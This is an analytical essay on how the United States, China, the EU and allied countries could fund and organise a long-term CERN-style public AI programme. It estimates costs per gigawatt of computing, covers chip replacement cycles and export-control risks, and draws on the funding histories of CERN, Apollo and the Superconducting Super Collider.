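# Paying for and organising a long-term public AI programme in the United States, China, Europe and allied countries

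## What a CERN-style public AI programme is

A CERN-style public AI programme is a research organisation that governments would fund for decades to do work in artificial intelligence that universities cannot afford and companies have little reason to share. It is named after CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Researchers, think tanks and the president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, have proposed similar programmes. The proposed costs range from a few billion dollars a year to a hundred billion, so it matters which economies could pay and which could keep paying for twenty years.

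European governments founded CERN in 1954 because none of them could pay alone for accelerators, the machines physicists use to collide particles. Member states (23 in 2024) pay into a common budget under a treaty, CERN builds and runs the machines, and visiting physicists use them. Stix (2021), a survey of European AI policy, reports 2,633 staff and 12,236 users at the end of 2017. Chatham House, a London policy institute, says that CERN has kept to fundamental science and has not worked on technical standards, and that its treaty status protects it from political pressure better than any national laboratory's status could.

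The AI counterpart of the accelerator is a data centre full of specialised processors. *Compute* is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. An *AI chip* is a processor built for this work, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Chips differ in speed, so analysts often count them in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022. A *training run* is the single long computation that produces a model. Thousands of chips work in parallel, typically for weeks or months, to adjust the model's internal numbers to fit its training data. A *frontier model* is as capable, or nearly as capable, as the best model at the time. Staying at the frontier is expensive because a laboratory has to keep replacing its chips, whereas an accelerator stays useful for decades.

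### How "CERN for AI" entered politics

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher whose start-up Uber had bought, proposed an international AI programme modelled on CERN in a New York Times op-ed in July 2017, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. Its mission would be to teach machines to read. Marcus thought university laboratories were too small for this, because a machine that truly reads needs advances in parsing sentences, representing knowledge and inferring what a text leaves unsaid, and any one of these could occupy a laboratory for a lifetime. Companies had the money but, in his view, spent it on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. CERN had thousands of scientists, billions of dollars and tightly defined projects, and it shared its results. The largest "open" AI effort he could find for comparison was OpenAI, which then had about 50 staff.

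His forecast about companies was wrong. Within a few years, corporate laboratories used the statistical methods he doubted to build systems that read and write fluently. A public programme now needs a different justification, and its advocates mostly base their case on who owns the technology and whether anyone outside the companies can study it.

Stix lists the proposal as "CERN for AI", a phrase the op-ed does not use, with Marcus as its only advocate and its status as unclear. Two campaigns with far more backing appeared in 2018. Prominent machine-learning researchers started the European Lab for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), seeking a cross-national laboratory and later a European doctoral programme. The Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE) gathered more than 1,900 supporters for a wider agenda covering all branches of AI. Supporters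 of both soon agreed to campaign together for shared computing "at Google scale". CLAIRE, now called CAIRNE, has promoted the CERN comparison ever since.

The idea of a "CERN for AI" reached the top of EU politics in July 2024, when Ursula von der Leyen was seeking a second term as Commission president. In political guidelines on the European Commission's website, she promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". Reddel and Pataki (2024) wrote in *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* that she had embraced the "CERN for AI" idea. That reading was generous, because it relied on one sentence that gave no budget, site or legal form.

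In February 2025 she used the phrase itself, but for something else. Launching a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", AI computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, she called the partnership with private investors "akin to a CERN for AI", according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). By October the label was being used for something different again, a "virtual institute" called the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), as EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) reported.

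Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, argued in early 2026 that the EU's initiatives fell short of a real CERN-style institution, and called for a single, publicly governed centre under a treaty. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises their case.

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The laboratory is to work on frontier models and should open in the second quarter of 2027 with over €1 billion in initial funding, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

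### Four purposes under one name

The proposals behind the phrase have four distinct purposes, and a government that signs up to one has not signed up to the others.

The most modest version is shared computing for scientists. In April 2024 the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors recommended a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS), which would give academics the computing power, data and training to use AI in their own fields. Science|Business' *EU science advisers back call for a ‘CERN for AI’* (2024) describes the plan and the disagreement over it. Nicole Grobert, who chaired the advisers, thought a single physical site outdated and wanted every part of Europe included. Kimmo Koski, who coordinates the consortium behind the LUMI supercomputer, thought it cheaper and better to expand existing centres, and pointed out that most CERN scientists already work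 from elsewhere. Hoos objected that the plan neglected industry and public administration, and that officials could carry it out by rebranding existing programmes at almost no cost. He had some reason to worry, since RAISE, which has much the same purpose, started with a €107 million pilot inside the EU's existing research programme, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission unveils RAISE virtual institute to drive AI breakthroughs in science* (2025).

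Other advocates want an institute for AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. In Chatham House's sketch, the institute would probably not control the most capable models. It would test and compare models built by others and supply what companies tend to underprovide, such as robustness benchmarks and auditing tools. For this it would need its own computing and privileged access to companies' newest models and training data. The CERN comparison is weak here because CERN owns its accelerators, while the institute would depend on private firms for the models it studied. Chatham House also reports a concern that researchers who join the institute would be moving away from the laboratories where the risks arise.

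A laboratory that trains frontier models itself is a much bigger undertaking. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes one that would gather top researchers, give them world-class resources and autonomy, and have them build AI systems that people can trust. An earlier report from the think tank, *CERN for AI*, argued that competing in large general-purpose models requires pooled European funding. Its article *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that being competitive with the leading companies by 2026 would take about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units. Each GB200 joins two GPUs to a conventional processor, so this is about 400,000 AI chips, as many as the four gigafactories would hold combined.

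Some plans fall in between. The Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and the Bologna professor Pierluigi Contucci are promoting a European centre. According to Unibo Magazine, it would be a scientific institute, strong in theory, with ever-growing computing power and close ties to start-ups.

The most radical version is an exclusive project, in which one international body takes over frontier development and private companies stop or hand over their work. None of the European plans goes this far. According to Chatham House, Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, thinks an international institution could make research safer in a controlled and centralised setting, free of the profit motive. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came fairly near the idea in an interview at Davos in January 2026 (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). Asked whether he would advocate a pause on bigger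 models if every other major company agreed to one, he said "I think so", and recalled an old dream that developers would collaborate "in a scientific way" as artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) came close. An exclusive project would go further than a voluntary pause, because governments would have to forbid large private training runs to prevent any company with enough chips from carrying on.

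### What the purpose decides

Cost depends mostly on how closely the institution must keep up with the best private laboratories. A biologist who wants AI to sort microscope images can use older chips. A safety institute needs enough compute to run and probe frontier models, which is far less than training them takes. A frontier laboratory has to match its competitors' training runs, then do so again with the next generation of hardware. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports private commitments to EFAI of €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year, which looks small for its aim. An exclusive project might cost less than a competing one because it would have no rival to outspend, though governments would probably have to compensate the companies it displaced.

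CERN shares its results with the world, which was a large part of its appeal for Marcus. A computing service for scientists can do the same, but a safety institute can do so only in part. Chatham House reports a concern that some evaluations may require a copy of a company's model, which could damage the company's business and let the model spread before anyone has tested it properly. The problem is smaller for research on the inner workings of models, which may not need the latest ones. A frontier laboratory would be a target for theft, because anyone who copies a finished model's files gets the product of the whole training run. The Centre for Future Generations accordingly lists security among its four critical elements, with scale, entrepreneurial leadership and benefit-sharing. An exclusive project would need the tightest protection, because it would hold the only systems of their kind.

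Secrecy in turn limits membership. A computing network can admit almost any country that contributes. A safety institute would also want a broad membership, above all the United States and China, where most leading laboratories are. Chatham House suspects that their rivalry makes a new international body harder to start now than it was after the Second World War. States that jointly own a frontier model have to trust one another with it, which favours a smaller membership. A Commission source told Science|Business that, given the sensitivity of AI, member states would struggle even to agree on a central site. However, a project meant to be exclusive has to include every state able to run a rival.

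At the secretive end of this range, a better comparison may be the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The US government directed it under military command, with British and Canadian help, towards a single weapon, and it finished the job in about three years. Many countries fund CERN, which has no military purpose and no end date. American calls for a national AI project tend to invoke the Manhattan Project and European ones CERN, but neither name is a reliable guide to what is being proposed. A European laboratory that kept its models secret in order to catch up with foreign rivals would have much in common with the Manhattan Project, even if it were named after CERN. For the budget, the main difference is duration. A country at war will accept three years of extraordinary spending, but a twenty-year programme needs the consent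 of peacetime finance ministries, which CERN has had for more than seventy years.

### Three tests for a long commitment

Whether an economy could sustain such a programme depends on its cost as a share of national output and public spending, whether the government can commit the money beyond one budget or election, and whether it can get the chips and electricity.

The cost test needs a specific price, and "a hundred-billion-dollar programme" is ambiguous. It could mean $100 billion over twenty years, which is $5 billion a year, or $100 billion every year, which is $2 trillion over the same period. In a real request, CLAIRE and the robotics association euRobotics asked for €100 billion over six years, or nearly €17 billion a year. Three sizes cover most of the range. A small programme costs about $5 billion a year, or $100 billion over twenty years; a middle one about $12 billion a year,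 or $240 billion; and a large one $100 billion a year, or $2 trillion. Comparing these costs with economic output shows how large a burden each would be for a given economy. Comparing them with public spending is a stricter test, since the programme would compete with pensions and defence for the same money.

A government's ability to pay for a long-term programme is of limited use if the next parliament can stop the funding. Binding multi-year funding is any arrangement that makes stopping hard, such as a treaty contribution or a fund that a government fills in advance. Ordinary budgets cover far too short a period. The US Congress appropriates most research money yearly, and the EU's long-term budget, which all member states must approve, lasts seven years.

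Even a well-funded programme cannot buy processors that another government refuses to export, or electricity that the local grid cannot deliver. In 2024, Chatham House described specialised AI chips as undersupplied. It also saw an advantage over physics in how quickly a data centre can be expanded. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked for a decade on the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest accelerator, whereas a data centre is modular and its owner can add to it much faster once the parts arrive.

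## What the programme would cost

*CERN for AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations in 2024, is the fullest public costing of a European frontier laboratory. It puts the cost of the first three years at €30–35 billion. The think tank lists its assumptions, so readers can check each item and see which are out of date.

### From chips to a budget

Processors are the largest item, at €13 billion for 200,000 GB200s priced at about €65,000 each. Chips in a training run constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow links would leave them idle, so the think tank adds 28% for connections inside each rack of servers and 15% for connections between racks. Its total includes roughly €5 billion for these connections. Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment cost €14 million per megawatt of computing equipment, or €6.5 billion for 470 megawatts. The laboratory would therefore have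 spent about €24.5 billion before training any models.

Running it for three years would cost another €7 billion. Most of that, €4.5 billion, would pay 3,000 staff an average of €500,000 a year. CERN has nearly as many employees, but no European public laboratory pays that much. The salaries are meant to compete with companies such as Google DeepMind, which, according to the report, offer top researchers millions of dollars in equity. Electricity would cost €1.5 billion, and maintenance and administration €1 billion.

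The electricity cost and the 470 megawatts of power both look wrong. On the report's own assumptions (7 cents per kilowatt-hour, chips busy 80% of the time, and a quarter extra for cooling and losses), the electricity would cost about €0.9 billion. But the chips probably need more than 470 megawatts. Nvidia sells GB200s in racks of 36 that draw around 120 kilowatts, so 200,000 of them need something like 670 megawatts. Correcting both numbers adds almost €3 billion for buildings and brings electricity to about €1.2 billion. The total becomes €34 billion, which is still within the published range.

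The budget has no line for data. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that mid-sized powers build frontier models together, says most of the data needed is already public on the internet. The expensive part is expert labelling, in which specialists write or grade examples for a model to learn from. Companies pay for this labelling and keep the results, so a public laboratory would have to commission its own or persuade firms to license theirs.

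Prices have not moved dramatically since 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates in *The finances of AI* that a one-gigawatt American data centre filled with the same GB200 systems would cost $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Its earlier estimate, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, was $44 billion per gigawatt. With the power figure corrected, the think tank's plan comes to about €41 billion per gigawatt, which is a little expensive. Buyers in 2026 face a tight market, though. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% this year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

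Electricity is a small part of the cost. On Epoch AI's assumptions, it comes to about $0.6 billion a year per gigawatt, out of a total of $8.5 billion a year when the cost of hardware and buildings is spread over their lifetimes. If power cost twice as much in Europe as in America, the total would be only 7% higher. Getting a grid connection of that size is a harder problem than the price of power.

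The think tank's plan is no longer ambitious enough. Its cluster, which was meant to be competitive by 2026, is equivalent to about a million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, drawing 1.9 gigawatts. It cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026. The proposed European laboratory would have roughly an eighth of that. Much of the companies' capacity serves paying customers, which a research laboratory would not need to do, but the gap is too large for this to explain it fully.

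### What the three sizes buy

Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million per megawatt a year gives a rough idea of how much computing capacity the small, middle and large programmes could sustain. This assumes that each spends four-fifths of its budget on computing and the rest on people, data and administration. The small programme, at $5 billion a year, could keep about 0.5 gigawatts running and up to date, which is a quarter of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and somewhat less than the think tank's cluster needs. The middle programme, at $12 billion, could sustain about 1.1 gigawatts. The large one, at $100 billion, could sustain more than nine, close to the "low double-digit" gigawatts that OpenAI expects to have in 2027.

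The small programme would be a serious research facility that trails the frontier, while the large one would compete at the frontier for as long as its budget kept pace. The middle programme could train strong models, but it would have to choose carefully which ones.

The table gives each programme's yearly cost as a share of output. The output figures are the IMF's forecasts for 2026 (*World Economic Outlook*, 2026). They use market exchange rates, which suit a programme that buys most of its equipment in dollars.

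| Economy | Output in 2026 ($ trillion) | Small ($5bn a year) | Middle ($12bn a year) | Large ($100bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32.6 | 0.015% | 0.037% | 0.31% |
| China | 21.5 | 0.023% | 0.056% | 0.46% |
| European Union | 22.8 | 0.022% | 0.053% | 0.44% |
| Japan | 4.3 | 0.12% | 0.28% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 4.3 | 0.12% | 0.28% | 2.3% |
| United States and EU together | 55.4 | 0.009% | 0.022% | 0.18% |

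Any of the five could pay for the small programme, which would cost the EU about $11 per inhabitant a year. Even the middle programme would cost Japan or Britain less than 0.3% of output, which is a lot for a single research project but feasible. The large programme would cost Britain about as much as its armed forces do, so Britain and Japan could join it only as junior partners. The United States, China and the EU each have the money for it, but spending 0.3–0.5% of output every year for twenty years would make it one of the largest civilian projects any of them has undertaken.

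These shares hold only if the budget rises with prices. At 2% inflation, a programme fixed at $5 billion a year would lose about a third of its purchasing power over twenty years, and its power to hire AI researchers would probably fall further.

### Buying the computers four or five times

A laboratory that wants to stay current can reasonably plan to replace its AI chips every four to five years. The old chips may still run after that, but newer ones do so much more with the same electricity and floor space that keeping the old ones wastes both.

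Over twenty years, the Centre for Future Generations' cluster would cost €125–143 billion, or €6.3–7.2 billion a year at constant prices. Chips and connections cost €18 billion each time the laboratory buys them. It would buy them four times if they last five years, for €72 billion, or five times if they last four years, for €90 billion. Running costs of about €2.3 billion a year add €47 billion. The buildings add €6.5 billion, assuming that they can take each new generation of chips without major rebuilding, which is optimistic given how quickly the power density of racks has been rising.

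That puts a plan advertised at €30–35 billion between the small and middle programmes, with a twenty-year cost about four times the advertised figure. If a finance ministry approved only the first three years, it would own a cluster nearly due for replacement and have no money to replace it.

The annual cost depends heavily on how long the chips last. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt site costs $13 billion a year if the IT equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. A public programme can extend the useful life of its chips by passing older processors on to university scientists, an option that a frontier company may value less.

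Replacing all the chips at once requires a payment of €18 billion every few years, and each payment gives a hostile government an opportunity to cancel. Replacing a fifth of them every year would spread the spending evenly and make the budget easier to defend. However, large training runs work best on big blocks of identical chips, and a laboratory that buys in small batches ends up with several generations that do not work well together. Buying in two or three staggered blocks would be a sensible compromise.

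Each purchase would buy more computing than the last. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective per year, according to Epoch AI, so the same money buys roughly three to four times as much computing after four or five years. If this continued, the programme's final purchase would be 50 to 70 times as powerful as its first. The programme would still fall behind if AI kept advancing at its current pace.

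### Why no budget can follow the frontier

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a public laboratory that matched the record on its opening day would have less than a third of the record capacity a year later. After four years, when its first chips were due for replacement, it would have less than 1%.

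Keeping up would mean spending more every year. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, an increase of about 1.9-fold a year. If that rate continued, the leading cluster would cost $141 billion in 2031, more than the large programme's annual budget. In 2035 it would cost $1.8 trillion, nearly as much as the large programme would spend in two decades. In 2038 it would cost $12.6 trillion, about a tenth of world output in 2026.

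No one is going to build what these projections imply, and the projections themselves become inconsistent within about a decade. The cost of the leading training run rises from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, or about 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, by the mid-2030s a single run would cost more than the machine it ran on. The important questions for a public programme are when the growth will slow and who will still be spending then.

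Private spending on AI is already close to some limits. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. American investment in data centres and their equipment reached 1.4% of US output in the first quarter, double its share before the boom. In June Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To keep expanding after that, they would have to draw on savings or borrow.

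The leading laboratories' computing power has been growing faster than the industry's because they are taking over chips that others used before. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two laboratories have a fifth of the world's AI compute and keep up those rates, they will have about 80% within five years. From then on they could grow only as fast as the industry, and fourfold growth would require total spending to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow that fast only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

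A slowdown would suit a public programme rather well. A steady budget is of little use against leaders who quadruple their computing every year, but it is reasonably effective if their computing grows by a third a year. The programme would therefore find it hardest to compete in its first few years, when it would also be slowest because it has to find a site, agree its rules and hire staff. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop when spending levels off, because companies would go on adding chips and training new models, so a government trying to catch up during a plateau should expect the leaders to keep improving.

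A single AI company can spend more on compute than the small or middle programme would spend on everything. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That is half of the large programme's yearly budget. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's data centres and part of another, which is more than the middle programme's entire yearly budget. Anthropic's total spending on compute was reportedly due to double to about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than the small programme's budget for the whole year.

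### Better algorithms and fewer chips

Recent evidence suggests that computing matters less than the spending on it implies. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that this covers only most of the models, so the company's largest may have used more.

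The European cluster of 200,000 GB200s, running at 40% of its rated speed, would perform 10^26 operations in only about three days. The small programme could carry out such a run many times a year. If frontier models need no more than this, a shortage of chips for the final training run would not keep a public laboratory from the frontier.

Anthropic trains its models economically, but it probably had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025 and has been renting more compute as fast as it can. Besides serving customers, this compute runs the experiments that find better algorithms. The final training run is cheap partly because the company has already paid for many trial runs. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

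Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the relationship with a simple model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With these exponents, a laboratory with half of a rival's research compute needs about 1.8 times the rival's research labour to make up the difference, and one with a tenth needs 6.6 times. The exponents are assumptions, and the equation understates the disadvantage of a laboratory short of chips, because it assumes that enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. As Tadepalli says, researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work. "Labour" in the model also includes the work of AI systems, which need chips too.

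Some discoveries may be impossible to make in small experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help little or not at all in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In his invented example, one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A laboratory that could test only at the small scale would probably discard the technique.

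A programme with plenty of talent but fewer chips gains most from better algorithms when the level of capability it needs stays fixed, because they make any given level cheaper every year. The Centre for Future Generations noted in 2024 that GPT-4o mini cost users 100 to 200 times less than the original GPT-4 had sixteen months earlier, at what seemed comparable performance. A safety institute or a computing service for scientists gets that saving in full, but a laboratory trying to match the frontier does not, since its rivals apply the same improvements to larger clusters and keep their best methods secret.

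Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less, and they count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That count overstates the talent available to the bridge powers, their name for mid-sized economies with real AI strengths, because it includes people who left for California years ago. Bringing them back would take high salaries and, above all, enough chips for each to test ideas. A middle programme would probably do better with several hundred well-equipped researchers pursuing methods that the companies neglect than with 3,000 who have to wait for chips.

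### Whose chips

Whatever its size, a programme outside the United States would depend on American chip designs. The leading laboratories mainly use chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. Several allies therefore provide an essential part of the supply chain, but none can yet mass-produce a competitive AI chip without the others and the United States. China is building its own chips because the United States restricts which ones it can buy.

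The American government claims authority over exports of these chips even when they are made abroad, because they rely on American technology. Friendly countries cannot count on access either. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most of the world, including EU members such as Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. A European laboratory spread over several member states would have had to plan around both decisions within four months.

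Renting chips still leaves a programme dependent on the United States because, as the Centre for Future Generations notes, the major cloud companies that rent them out are all American. Abecassis and colleagues accept renting as a way to begin but warn that the vulnerability grows with time. Owning the chips is safer, because a government that changes its export rules cannot easily switch off machines that a laboratory already has. But the government can block sales of the next generation, and a programme that renews its computers every four or five years would face that risk about once in every American presidential term.

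## What kept large public science projects funded, and what ended them

A rich country can afford a large research programme and still cancel it. The programme's survival also depends on political capacity, which here means a government's ability to keep paying when costs rise, the first supporters leave office and results are still years away. Political capacity has no standard measure, so the best evidence is how governments treated earlier projects. CERN is still running. The Apollo programme lost its budget after reaching the Moon. The US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, when most of it was still unbuilt. ITER, an international fusion reactor, is very late and far over budget, but its members are still building it.

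### CERN's treaty and its steady budget

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires each member state to pay in proportion to its national income, averaged over three years. The Council, which governs the laboratory, can cap the largest shares and reduce those of poorer members. Because a formula sets the shares, a government that wants to pay less has to argue for a smaller budget for everyone or ask for an exception.

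Each member state sends two delegates to the CERN Council but has one vote, so Estonia's vote counts as much as Germany's. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, one delegate represents the government and the other the country's scientists, and the Council tries to get close to unanimity even where a simple majority would do. The budget needs a two-thirds majority of the states voting. The large payers have some protection in the Finance Committee, which advises the Council. Under the voting rules printed on CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year* (2026), the committee's recommendations need the support of a majority of states and 51% of all contributions. Germany, Britain and France pay 48% between them, so they could block a recommendation with the help of almost any fourth country.

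Member states pay modest sums for CERN. CERN's *2026 annual contributions* lists 25 member states paying a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs, or roughly $1.5 billion. Germany pays 252 million francs, about three francs per inhabitant, while Britain pays 186 million, France 160 million and Estonia 2 million. Ten associate members, among them India and Brazil, add 44 million. Together, the member states spend roughly 0.005% of their output on CERN, about a quarter of what the small AI programme would cost the EU.

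Leaving CERN is easier than its reputation suggests. A member can give notice in any year and leave at the end of the following financial year, so a hostile government can withdraw in less than two years. Two other rules discourage leaving. When the Council approves a new machine, it can set a minimum period for which participants must stay and a limit on what they will spend in that time, and it cannot change either if a participant objects. A state that leaves also loses its claim to any money left over if CERN ever dissolved, which only the remaining members would share. A country that joins late has to contribute to what the others have already spent.

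Few member states have left CERN or openly considered leaving. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, though Spain rejoined in 1983. Britain held an inquiry into its membership in 1984 and stayed. AIP's *Christopher Llewellyn Smith*, an interview with the inquiry's scientific adviser, discusses the inquiry. In 2009 Austria's science minister announced that the country would withdraw, but the chancellor overruled him within two weeks.

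### How CERN paid for the Large Hadron Collider

A big machine costs most in the middle of its construction, but CERN's income is roughly flat from year to year. CERN therefore first planned to build the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in two stages, and its Council approved this plan in December 1994. According to Europhysics News (1995), on a constant budget with no outside help, the machine would reach 10 trillion electronvolts in 2004 and its full 14 trillion in 2008. With enough money from non-members, it could reach full energy in 2004.

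CERN got the money for the Large Hadron Collider partly because the United States had just cancelled its rival collider. Canada, India, Japan and Russia signed agreements to take part, the CERN Council approved construction in one stage at the end of 1996, and the United States joined a year later, according to CERN's *Switching on the Large Hadron Collider*. But the member states cut CERN's budget at the same time, which left nothing in reserve. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) puts the cut at 900 million francs and quotes CERN's research director, Roger Cashmore, calling it "an extra present".

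In September 2001 CERN's managers admitted that the LHC would cost 850 million francs more than the 2.6 billion they had allotted. Magnets accounted for about 330 million of this and a computing grid for 120 million. The Council was furious, and a request for 4% more from the members was poorly received. CERN therefore paid for most of the overrun from its own future budgets. Physics Today's *CERN Outlines Plan to Pay for LHC* (2002) describes a plan to save about 500 million francs over eight years by running an older accelerator for fewer hours and cutting fellowships and research on future accelerators, and to finish paying in 2010 instead of 2008. Switzerland advanced 90 million francs of its future dues. Some 1,200 employees demonstrated against the plan.

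CERN borrowed to cover the peak in construction spending on the Large Hadron Collider. In December 2002 the European Investment Bank, which the EU's member states own, lent it €300 million for the final phase of construction. CERN (2002) noted that the Council had foreseen a loan when it approved the project. CERN could repay the loan because its member states would keep contributing after construction ended, when the collider would cost much less each year.

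The LHC first ran in September 2008, broke down nine days later and began its research programme in March 2010. By then, no member country had left CERN over the cost, which had passed 4.3 billion francs by 2009. Including staff and equipment from partner countries, the total approached $10 billion, according to *A bridge too far*, a history of the LHC's American rival (Riordan, 2016).

A constant budget is less effective at funding a much larger project. CERN's proposed next collider would cost an estimated 15 billion francs, about twelve years of members' contributions, and the laboratory has to find political support and extra money before the Council decides, which it hopes to do by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026).

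### Apollo's eight years

Apollo is the usual example of how much a democracy can spend on technology when it has the political will. When President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, NASA, the American space agency, was spending $0.7 billion a year. By 1966 it was spending $5.9 billion, nearly 0.8% of US output and more than 4% of federal spending. Around 400,000 people worked on the programme for NASA, its contractors and universities.

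NASA's spending began to fall as a share of US economic output three years before the first Moon landing, reaching about 0.36% in 1970 and 0.2% in 1975. The agency cancelled the last three planned landings although it had already paid for the rockets, and two of the Saturn V rockets became museum exhibits.

Few research programmes have had better political protection than Apollo. President Kennedy had set its goal before he was assassinated, the United States was competing with the Soviet Union, and NASA had put large centres in Texas, Alabama, Florida, Louisiana and Mississippi, whose members of Congress were unusually powerful. Funding still fell from its peak once the Vietnam War and new social programmes competed for money and the United States was clearly winning the race. NASA survived with a budget that was a quarter of its former share of national output, and its centres in those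 states are still open.

The large AI programme would take 0.31% of American output. In the federal budget's historical tables, NASA spent more than that share in only eight years, from 1963 to 1970. A twenty-year programme of that size would need to sustain its funding for twelve years longer than NASA did. The small and middle programmes would cost far less than NASA did even in 1975, so Apollo's decline has little bearing on them.

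### The collider that Congress cancelled

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) was to be an 87-kilometre ring under Texas, with almost three times the LHC's design energy. President Reagan approved it to restore American leadership in particle physics. It was a national project that other countries could help pay for.

The estimated cost of the Superconducting Super Collider was $4.4 billion when Reagan approved it, $5.9 billion two years later and $8.3 billion two years after that, according to Physics Today. By 1993 it was above $11 billion. In testimony from Congress's audit office, *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, Rezendes (1993) attributed about $1.2 billion of the last increase to items the Department of Energy had left out, such as most of the cost of the detectors. At least $1.6 billion came from the government's decision to save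 money by paying more slowly.

Slower payment raised the collider's total cost because managers, offices and standing contracts cost the same each year however little gets built, and inflation raises the price of everything left to buy. The collider's laboratory calculated that if federal funding were held at $650 million a year, construction would take 18 months longer and cost $570 million more. The president's budget projected $551 million for 1995. At $550 million a year, the laboratory found, construction would never finish, because overheads and inflation would consume most of the money after 2000.

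Foreign partners were supposed to contribute $1.7 billion to the Superconducting Super Collider. By December 1992 about $15 million had arrived, and the Department of Energy was confident of receiving only $400 million by 1999. Japan was the main hope. In early 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, drafted a letter for President Clinton to send to the Japanese prime minister, asking for $1 billion. The National Security Council objected that the letter might suggest the collider mattered more to Washington than Japanese aid to Russia. Riordan, who found the memos in Clinton's presidential library, says nobody sent the letter.

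In 1989 the House of Representatives voted 331 to 92 to go ahead with the Superconducting Super Collider. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after about $2 billion had been spent, including money from Texas. *Looking Back* (1993), from the American Institute of Physics, says that 81 of the 113 first-term members who voted opposed the project. Many of them had promised to cut spending. They did not dispute the physics, which even a leader of the opposition called good science, but few of their colleagues could have said what the collider was for.

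GAO's testimony *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (April 1992) said that the more Congress invested in the project, the more likely it was to continue, even if costs rose and other countries did not pay. Congress cancelled the project eighteen months later. The money already spent was a weak argument for continuing because four-fifths of the work remained.

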